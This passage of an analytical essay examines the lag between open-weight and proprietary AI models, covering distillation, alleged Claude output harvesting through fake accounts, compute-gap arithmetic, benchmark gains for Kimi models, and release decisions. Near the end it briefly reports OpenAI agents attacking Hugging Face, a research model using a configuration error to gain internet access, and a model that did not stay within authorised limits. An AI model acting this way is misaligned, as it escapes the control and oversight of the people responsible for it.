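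The two estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled, because they wanted to know how much capability a given training run produces by itself. Scher kept them in, since a follower is free to learn from existing models. Scher's estimate is therefore more relevant to catching up. It is of little use for judging whether a follower can overtake the leader, because it measures how quickly the resources needed to reach a capability level fall after someone has reached it.

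### What distillation transfers

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from all the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to possible next words. A customer of a paid service usually gets only the finished text, but can still use it to train a student in several ways. The simplest is to send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers and train the student on the rest. The customer can also ask the teacher to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which gives the student worked examples. Another option is to have the teacher write tasks for reinforcement learning and grade the student's attempts, in which case the student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's answers.

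This takes little data compared with the first stage of training. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into a set of smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whereas Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Ho lists how well the smaller models did:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
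| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. But it lost more than half on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge, and almost two-thirds on AIME, whose problems are harder. Ho finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given GPQA score.

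The evidence on broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed. OpenAI's small "mini" models appear to be several times smaller than the models they learned from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall. Ho guesses from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of a few, but probably not by a factor of ten.

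The ability to do long tasks with tools is harder to distil. Models usually learn it through large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers who spread the requests over many accounts.

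| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

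The volumes imply very different amounts of help. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total would be enough to improve a model's post-training considerably. DeepSeek's would be less than half the amount it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so imitating Claude's answers can't explain much of its progress. DeepSeek might have gained more by using Claude to grade its own model's work, since short judgements can guide a lot of training.

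In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the more specific claim that Moonshot had built a platform for distilling American models on a large scale and had used Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). People had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it did so in a significant share of them. This shows that text written by or about Claude had reached K3's training data, but not whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or which version of Claude it came from, because the public internet is full of Claude's answers. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026)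 said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

Anthropic published a further report on Moonshot in September. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which follows a Bloomberg story, Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot later trained Kimi on those answers. In the same report, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of distillation. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that such accusations against Chinese companies had no factual or legal basis.

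Anthropic's account is detailed, and the later report adds to the earlier one. But Anthropic holds most of the evidence, competes with the accused companies and uses the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Large-scale collection of Claude's answers seems likely, but there is much less public evidence for the claim that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable 5.

Even if all the allegations are true, they don't establish how many months further behind open-weight models would be without distillation, and no published study appears to have measured this. A direct test would require training the same model at full scale with and without the teacher's outputs, which only the accused companies could do.

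### A tenth of the compute

Individual models can differ less in training compute than companies do in budget. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. At release it was only 2.2 months behind the proprietary leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, so by that measure it had at least matched GPT-5 with about 15% of the compute. A 6.6-fold saving in eight and a half months works out to about 14-fold a year, near Scher's median. That rate would be lower if GPT-5 took less compute than Epoch estimates, and it includes whatever DeepSeek learned from other companies' models. These estimates don't show how far DeepSeek trailed the leaders in compute in April 2026, because GPT-5 was no longer the leading model by then.

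A simple calculation turns a difference in compute into a waiting time. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 6-fold a year, and a developer has a tenth of the compute that today's best model took. The developer can match that model once the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. At 16-fold a year it takes 10 months, and at 60-fold just under 7.

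The observed lag on broad public measures is only four to six months. Requirements would have to fall 100-fold a year for that alone to close a tenfold gap in six months, which is faster than any of the main estimates.

The smaller developer catches up partly because its compute also grows. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, of which better methods and data explain about 0.3. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If the smaller developer's compute grows just as fast, it stays at a tenth of the leader's, but its models improve as if its compute were growing 27-fold a year (6-fold from better methods and data, multiplied by 4.5-fold from added compute). It then reaches the leader's current level in a little over eight months. A smaller compute gap between individual training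 runs and some help from distillation would shorten the wait further.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Time to match today's best model |
|---|---|
| Tenfold gap, follower's compute stays fixed | 15 months |
| Follower's compute grows 4.5-fold a year | 8.4 months |
| The gap is 6.6-fold, as between GPT-5 and V4 Pro | 6.9 months |
| Distillation halves the remaining gap | 4.3 months |

The last assumption is illustrative, since nobody knows the true saving. The table shows that modest help from distillation would be enough to produce the observed lag, so distillation would not need to be the main cause. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag on private tests is 8 to 10 months, close to the second row's estimate, which assumes no distillation.

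The follower does not overtake the leader after any of these waiting times. In the second row, the follower matches today's best model in 8.4 months, but by then the leader has made another 8.4 months of progress. With fixed compute, the follower would improve only about half as fast as the frontier. It would eventually match any given model but keep falling further behind the newest one.

### Can a follower pass the leader?

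Several writers have given reasons to think that open-weight developers will keep approaching the leaders without passing them. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls perpetual catch-up the current equilibrium. The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that heavy reliance on distillation limits how capable Chinese models can become, and that American companies learn from the failures of a worldwide base of serious users. Together with Ho's point about compute, the argument runs:

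1. A follower learns by copying, and copying can't produce an ability that the original lacks.
2. It has less compute, so it can't make up the difference by training more.
3. It has fewer demanding users, so it learns less about where its models fail.
4. Therefore it can reach the level of each existing leader but can't pass the current one.

The first premise is true of a developer that only imitates. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teacher when the work can be checked independently. For example, if a program tests whether code runs correctly, the student model can be rewarded for a solution that its teacher would never have found. A developer can also learn from several leaders with different strengths and surpass each of them in some area. Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on AutomationBench-AA, whose test questions are private, is hard to explain by imitation alone. But surpassing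 the teacher takes a lot of trial and error, and therefore compute, which makes the second premise more important.

That premise describes today's open-weight developers fairly well, but developers with large budgets can publish weights too. Meta, one of the richest companies in the industry, built Llama 3.1 405B, which came close to the record in 2024. A company with as much compute as the leaders could pass them by training a better model and releasing its weights. Money doesn't guarantee this, as the weaker results of Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Ergo show. Rich companies also change their minds about publishing. Ho notes that Mark Zuckerberg called open source the path forward in 2024, but Meta then moved towards closed models and later planned to offer open versions eventually.

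Ho thinks the compute gap facing Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Export controls limit the chips they can buy, China's own chip production is behind, and American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Renting or smuggling chips could help. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers and used others in Thailand. Ho considers the longer run much harder to predict.

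The third premise has the least evidence. Gradient Flow doesn't measure how much user data improves a model. Moonshot also has plenty of users, and The Insider reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new ones a few days after launching K3 because it ran out of compute. In programming, developers can replace some user feedback with public code and automatic tests. But publishing weights does reduce the feedback a developer gets, because it learns nothing from people who run the model on their own machines or through another host.

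A follower could also overtake the leaders if the leaders made bad decisions. Ho suspects that xAI used its compute inefficiently on Grok 3 and Grok 4, and suggests that large companies may avoid risky ideas because a failed training run costs them much more. Small developers have more reason to try risky methods that save compute. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have to make serious mistakes at about the same time.

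The size of the invention needed can be estimated. Let E be how efficiently a developer turns compute into capability, and F the compute it uses. Ignoring distillation, the follower passes the leader when

E(follower) × F(follower) > E(leader) × F(leader).

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to be more than ten times as efficient to pass it. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, the follower's methods and data have to be about 15 months ahead of the leader's, even though the leader can read the follower's papers and study its published weights. Such a jump is possible, since by one estimate early reasoning models were equivalent to about a 10-fold gain in efficiency on mathematics and science tests. But OpenAI made that advance, with far more compute than the developers who copied it. If an open-weight developer made the next one, its lead might last only until others copied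 the method and finished a training run, which could take a few months.

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, and that distillation is their best chance of narrowing it. Ho doesn't rule out a breakthrough, and describes the essay's evidence as limited. Ho also notes that followers could face a further disadvantage even if the difference in compute stays the same, because leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research and have more compute to run them on.

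Overtaking on a single kind of work requires much less. Ho expects distillation to save far more when a developer cares about only a few narrow abilities. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, predicts that open models will stay close behind only in coding, because code is public and programs can check the answers. It doesn't predict that they will overtake there, and it expects the best proprietary models to keep opening up new and more valuable kinds of work.

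## How models improve after release

Moonshot raised Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index by 11 points in about three months while keeping the same base model. The leading proprietary developers also keep improving their models after release. Such gains bring open-weight models closer to the frontier only if they come faster than the gains in the leading proprietary models and the higher scores reflect better models.

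### Four reasons a score can rise

A model's weights stay the same once training ends, so the model doesn't learn from conversations with users unless someone trains a new version on them. When a model scores higher on the same test than it did a few months ago, someone has usually changed something.

The developer may have trained the same base further and released the result as a new version, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Outsiders may have downloaded the weights and trained them for their own purpose, such as handling one company's insurance claims. The weights may also be unchanged, and the better results may come from a better harness or more computation per answer. Or the company running the service may have changed it without saying so, for example by replacing the weights, editing the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, or reducing the computation each answer gets.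 These unannounced changes can make a model better or worse.

| What changed | Are the weights different? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained a new version | Yes | Run the old and new weights in one harness at the same effort setting |
| Outsiders trained the weights | Yes | Run the original and the retrained weights on the intended task and on unrelated ones |
| Tools or computation per answer | No | Run the same weights with and without the addition |
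| The service | Possibly | Repeat a saved set of questions regularly and, for an open-weight model, run a downloaded copy too |

The last check works much better for open-weight models. A tester can compare the service with a saved copy of the weights, which is certain not to have changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-6 Astra. An outside tester could show that Astra's answers had changed, but could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the weights, the instructions or the computation.

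### What Moonshot changed in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI started from K3 and ran a large round of reinforcement learning that covered hundreds of kinds of work at once, IT之家 reports. It had post-trained K3 itself differently, first training it on examples, then using reinforcement learning to make nine specialist versions for different subjects and effort levels, and finally combining them by distillation. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot reworked its training software so that extra computing power would keep producing gains.

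However, K3.1 Pro differs from K3 in architecture as well as training. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, found a change in 24 of its 93 layers, although kv.by reported that the architecture was the same. The change affects attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text while processing each new token. In K3, the 24 layers attended to all the earlier text. In K3.1 Pro, a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layers attend only to those, which is about 0.2% of a million-token text. The other 69 layers already used a form of attention that needs less computation, and they did not change.

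The change was meant to make long texts cheaper to process, so it probably didn't improve the model's answers directly. It could have helped indirectly, because the same budget would pay for more training on long tasks.

Moonshot also seems to have done more than post-training. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found security material in its "mid-training corpora" as well as in its reinforcement-learning tasks. Mid-training is a further round of training on selected text before reinforcement learning. Moonshot hasn't published how much each stage contributed. A score can't show this either, because training data, post-training, tools and effort settings can all affect the result alongside the architecture, as Raschka (2026) points out in a note on the index.

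### Where the 11 points came from

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3* scores K3 at 44 on version 4.3.2 of the index. K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, before the firm replaced that version, so a change of test doesn't explain the rise. Longer answers don't explain much of it either. According to kv.by, K3.1 Pro produced 14% more output tokens than K3, at almost the same cost per task ($1.98 versus $2.00).

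The gains varied widely between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 12.6% for K3 and 67% for K3.1 Pro. On SciCode, which tests how well a model writes programs for scientific research problems, the score rose only from 59.5% to about 61%.

In version 5 of the index, six of the nine tests have scores for both models. Multiplying the gain on each of these tests by the test's weight gives an estimate of the points it adds to the index. AA-Briefcase scores are Elo ratings, which the index converts into a share as (Elo − 500) / 2000.

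| Test and its weight in version 5 | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | 12.6% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) | 8.1% | 34% | 3.9 |
| AA-Briefcase (15%) | 1496 | 1678 | 1.4 |
| HLE-Diamond (10%) | 26.9% | 37% | 1.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 0.8 |
| GDP.pdf, questions about professional documents (5%) | 22.0% | 34.6% | 0.6 |

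The K3 scores come from Artificial Analysis. For K3.1 Pro, the AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf scores come from Moonshot's table, so those three gains are less certain. The two terminal tests make up only a quarter of the index but account for about 70% of the 13-point gain in the table, so an index without them would have shown a much smaller improvement.

### What the uneven gains say about the training

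Command-line tasks suit reinforcement learning because a developer can generate many of them and check the results with a program. It is therefore reasonable to expect the largest gains on this kind of work, whether or not Moonshot had Terminal-Bench in mind.

Part of the jump may also come from the way long tasks turn small improvements into large ones. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake at any step ruins it. A model with an error rate of e per step then succeeds with probability

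(1 − e)⁵⁰.

A success rate of 12.6% implies errors on 4.1% of steps, and a success rate of 67% implies errors on 0.8%. Raising reliability at each step from 96% to 99% would be enough to make a model look as if it had gained a new ability.

That is still a fivefold reduction in errors, and other tests show no comparable improvement. The score on Moonshot's own long coding test rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If that test also had 50 steps and worked the same way, the error rate would have fallen by just 15%. So K3.1 Pro didn't become five times as reliable at long programming work in general. Either the new training suited Terminal-Bench's tasks unusually well, or K3 had a weakness that the benchmark exposed and Moonshot fixed.

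Moonshot's security tests provide some of the best evidence that training on one kind of task can improve another. K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3 when Moonshot trained it with cybersecurity data, and 48 points higher without it. Finding a software flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so general practice at coding and using tools probably produced most of that gain. Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that nobody has independently verified the results.

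Reflection AI, an American company unrelated to the 2024 model Reflection 70B, saw a similar effect when it spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for a model called Beam. Beam's web-browsing scores rose during a phase with no browsing tasks, as Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* reports.

Training a model for particular tasks can therefore improve its performance on related ones, but testing is needed to see how far the gains extend. They extended from coding to security and web browsing but were close to zero on SciCode, so a company that needs scientific programs shouldn't expect much from K3.1 Pro just because the index rose by 11 points. Companies have more reason to switch if they need a model to operate software, because the improvement also appeared in Agent Arena's records of real use.

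### Higher scores from the same weights

K3's scores at low and maximum effort show how much a model's results can change without further training. Artificial Analysis reports the low-effort results in *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)* and the maximum-effort results on its main K3 page.

| Test | K3, low effort | K3, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 34 (estimate) | 44 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 46.9% |
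| CritPt (research-level physics) | 3% | 23.4% |
| SciCode | 53% | 59.5% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 49% | 58.3% |

The ten-point difference on the index between low and maximum effort is almost as large as the gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The two scores come from nearly identical versions of the index. Comparing K3 at low effort with K3.1 Pro at maximum effort would therefore make the new version's gain on the index look roughly twice as large as it was. On SciCode, moving from low to maximum effort added 6.5 points, about four times as much as K3.1 Pro's extra training did.

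Software can also combine several unchanged models. In October 2026 GitHub released Copilot Fusion, which divides programming work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's own harness on a separate index of coding agents, but cost half as much per task. Proprietary developers also benefit from better tools, so a new harness narrows the gap only if the open-weight model gains more from it.

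Small mistakes in the files published with a model can make it perform worse than its weights allow. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists two changes made two days later. The company removed the model's default instructions, because they might confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour, and corrected a marker in the template that formats images and other media. Someone who tested the model on the first day and again a week later might have seen a better score from identical weights.

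Moonshot announced both those corrections and its plan to add lower effort settings to K3 after launch. Without such an announcement, it can be hard to tell why a model's score changed. In July, Artificial Analysis measured 53% for K3 on AutomationBench-AA. By December, its page for K3 showed 58.3%. Moonshot may have improved its service, or Artificial Analysis may have changed the test or its harness. Running the downloaded weights through the current version of the test would help identify the cause. If they also scored about 58%, Moonshot's service would not explain the increase.

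### What outsiders can do with the weights

Outsiders could start training K3 on the day its weights came out. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the group worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to prepare two programs in advance, SGLang for running the model and Miles for reinforcement learning. They had to change a lot because K3's design breaks many assumptions built into such software.

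Few outsiders can afford to train on the same scale as a model's developer. Reflection trained for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, or roughly seven million processor-hours. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks from nearly a million practice environments. A firm that wants a model for one job needs far fewer tasks and can start with a much smaller model than K3.

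An outside developer can bring an open-weight model close to a leading proprietary model on a narrow task. DeepSeek did this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the retrained model was only two problems out of 30 behind OpenAI's o1, which is too small a difference to show that o1 was better. It was about 13 points behind o1 on GPQA, whose science questions depend more on knowledge.

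DeepSeek was better equipped than most outsiders because it had a strong reasoning model of its own to use as a teacher. Further training can also make a model worse, as happened with Reflection 70B.

A convincing test of a model that an outsider has retrained uses examples of the intended task that were not in its training data or its developer's trial runs. The tester should run the original weights, the retrained weights and the best proprietary model on those examples, giving the proprietary model the same tools and background documents. Comparing the original and retrained weights shows how much the training helped, and a few unrelated tests show whether it made the model worse at other tasks. If the retrained model does best, it has overtaken the proprietary models on that task only. It counts as an open-weight model only if its developer publishes the new weights, so a model that a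 bank retrains and keeps private would not qualify, however useful it is to the bank.

### Two lines of models on one scale

A company that releases a better version every few months may still not be closing in on the leader, as the Kimi K2 and GPT-5 lines show. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, has scores for both lines from the summer of 2025 to April 2026.

| Kimi version | ECI | GPT version | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
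| K2, July 2025 | 140.6 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 |
| K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 145.6 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 149.7 |
| K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 153.7 |
| – | – | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 156.1 |
| K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 158.2 |

The Kimi line gained 11.0 points in 283 days, or about 14 points a year. The GPT line gained 8.2 points in 259 days, or about 12 points a year. Moonshot improved its models slightly faster than OpenAI did, and the gap between the two lines shrank from 9.4 points at GPT-5's release to 6.6 at GPT-5.5's.

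The overall record, which includes OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions, rose a little faster than the GPT line. It went from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 159.35 for GPT-5.5 Pro over the same 259 days, which is about 13 points a year. If open-weight models gain o points a year and the frontier gains p, then over t years the gap changes by

(p − o) × t.

With p at 13 and o at 14, the gap shrinks by one point a year. In practice, Kimi K2 started about 7 points below the record. Nine months and three new versions later, K2.6 was 6.1 points below the record at release and 7.75 points below it three days after that, so Kimi had come no closer to the frontier.

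The difference between 13 and 14 points a year is too small to rely on. A one-point error in K2.6's score would change Kimi's yearly rate by 1.3 points, and Epoch's range of plausible values for K2.6 is about 11 points wide. Both sides appear to have improved at about the same speed.

These gains came from further pretraining as well as post-training. K2 Thinking was a version of K2 that reasons before answering, with the same architecture, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). For K2.5, Moonshot continued pretraining on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, nearly doubling the amount it had used for K2. Epoch estimates that training K2.5 took 38% more computing power than training K2 Thinking.

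That step nevertheless brought the smallest gain in the Kimi column, 2.6 points. Much of the extra training may have gone into understanding images, which a general index may not measure, and the scores are too uncertain to rank such small steps. Epoch has no estimates of training compute for GPT-5's successors. The two rates therefore compare the companies' overall progress and can't show whose post-training was better.

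*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* argues that open-weight developers relied too heavily on post-training during these years. Most of their base models stayed around a trillion parameters. The paper predicts that open-weight models will perform similarly to one another while the best proprietary models pull away, because open-weight developers have similar base models and use increasingly similar methods.

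Moonshot's next model gives this some support. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3, which had a new base with 2.8 trillion parameters, gained 13 points over K2.6 on the version of the index then in use, while using 21% fewer output tokens. Its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 33% to 46%, although it also became more likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. But K3.1 Pro then gained 11 points, mostly through further training of the same base, so post-training could still produce gains. Beam's scores were also still rising when Reflection's run ended.

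kv.by reported that K3.1 Pro would cut the open-weight deficit on the index from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights. Meanwhile, proprietary developers kept improving their models. On version 5 of the index, which is less favorable to K3.1 Pro, the model's deficit grew from 12 points in late October to 19 by mid-November.

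## How decisions to release or withhold models affect the comparison

Published lags are based on models that the public can use, so they depend on when developers release models as well as on what developers can build. A company that withholds its best model looks less capable than it is. In 2026 proprietary developers withheld, withdrew and shelved models, while open-weight developers published weights late and removed abilities from the published models.

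### How waiting changes the lag

Suppose a proprietary developer has a model with a certain score and waits W_p days before letting the public use it. An open-weight developer later reaches the same score and waits W_o days before publishing the weights. Then

lag in ability = published lag + W_p − W_o.

The published lag understates the lag in ability if the proprietary developer holds back its finished model for longer than the open-weight developer does, and overstates it in the reverse case. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, but Moonshot had already been selling the model for 12 days. If Anthropic had held back a finished Fable 5.1 for 45 days, the lag in ability would have been 64 + 45 − 12 = 97 days, or less if Moonshot had finished K3.1 Pro before it began selling it. The 45 days is an invented figure, since developers rarely say when a model first reached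 its final score.

A company choosing a model needs the published lag, because it can't use a model that hasn't been released. The lag in ability is more useful for judging how fast methods spread.

### Proprietary models that the public could not use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations among the members.

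The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block or limit risky work. For roughly six to ten weeks before then, public comparisons therefore did not include a model that capable. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5 on the same index, Ergo was actually seven to eight months behind.

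Anthropic has since limited what it withholds to a few fields. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model. They score 74.6% and 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science. For two cybersecurity tests and one on protein design, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score because Fable's safeguards interfere. Restricting Mythos 5.2 therefore probably has little effect on a general index, but a large one on comparisons in cybersecurity and biology.

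In those fields, an open-weight model could take first place because the proprietary models refuse the work. If testers count a refusal as a failure, a weaker model that attempts a hacking task will outscore a stronger one that declines it. Customers would notice the difference, so the open-weight model would have overtaken its rivals in the ordinary sense, but that wouldn't mean its developers had built a more capable model. CAISI avoided this problem by testing American models without their outer safeguards.

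Governments can also take a model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gives the length of the suspension as 19 days.

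Withdrawing a model changes the gap in scores but not the lag in time, because the date on which a proprietary model first reached a score stays the same. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, during the suspension, and it scored 10.5 points below Fable 5's record on Epoch AI's index. But nobody could use Fable 5 that day. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 3 points lower than Fable 5, so if it was the best model still on sale, the gap was about 7 points. The government order had narrowed the gap by almost as much as open-weight models gain in three months, and the gap widened again as soon as Fable 5 came back.

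### What results from unreleased models show

Companies sometimes publish research done by models they haven't released. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by such a model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

The two sets of cryptography findings that prompted Raschka to measure the lag on 3 December also came from unreleased models. One set appeared on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude found the results, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). One paper describes a theoretical attack that is far from practical, and the other three support the security of this type of encryption.

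On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption immediately. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said that this warning concerned a different discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic identified the source of that discovery in a joint statement, which ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) covered on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in existing cryptography "while testing unreleased models."

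These results are good evidence that both companies have unreleased models capable of original mathematics, but they can't be used to calculate a lag in months. The companies are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, along with their methods. The discoveries were made over "recent months," so some of the models may have gone on sale since. A released model might also have found the same weaknesses if given as much time and expert guidance.

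### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement and restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

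In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Pauses this short have little effect on the gap. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains about half a point in two weeks and just over one point in a month. OpenAI's rivals also kept working, and Google and Anthropic took turns at the top of the Artificial Analysis index that autumn. The new safeguards could slow OpenAI down for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

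OpenAI also held back a model it had already trained. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In the internal safety tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. thezvi has since reviewed a later version, Astra 6.2, so the decision didn't stop the product line for long, though the review doesn't settle whether 6.1 was ever released.

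### What open-weight developers hold back

Moonshot sold both of its 2026 flagships as services before publishing their weights. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, with weights following on about 27 July and on 4 November respectively. Raschka's 95-day lag for K3 would have been about 84 days if he had counted from the service's launch.

During such a wait, the model counts as proprietary. If K3.1 Pro had launched with the highest score of any model, it would have been the best proprietary model for 12 days.

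Other companies never publish the weights of their strongest models. The leading American laboratories don't release even their older ones, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above K3.1 Pro. If Meta had published its weights, the best open-weight model would still have trailed Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. But if Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 5.5, an open-weight model would have led the best remaining proprietary model by two points. An open-weight model can therefore take the lead because one company decides to publish its weights, even if no follower has caught up.

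The institute proposes that laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Requiring companies to publish every record-setting model within a fixed time would limit the lag between proprietary and open-weight models to that time. But open-weight models already match proprietary ones within about two to six months on broad public measures, so a rule that allowed a year would do little to shorten it.

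Licences can affect who can check a model's score. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that K3's weights came with a restrictive licence. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they sell K3.1 Pro as a service. If fewer hosts offer a model, testers who rent it have fewer services to compare when they suspect a host has configured it badly.

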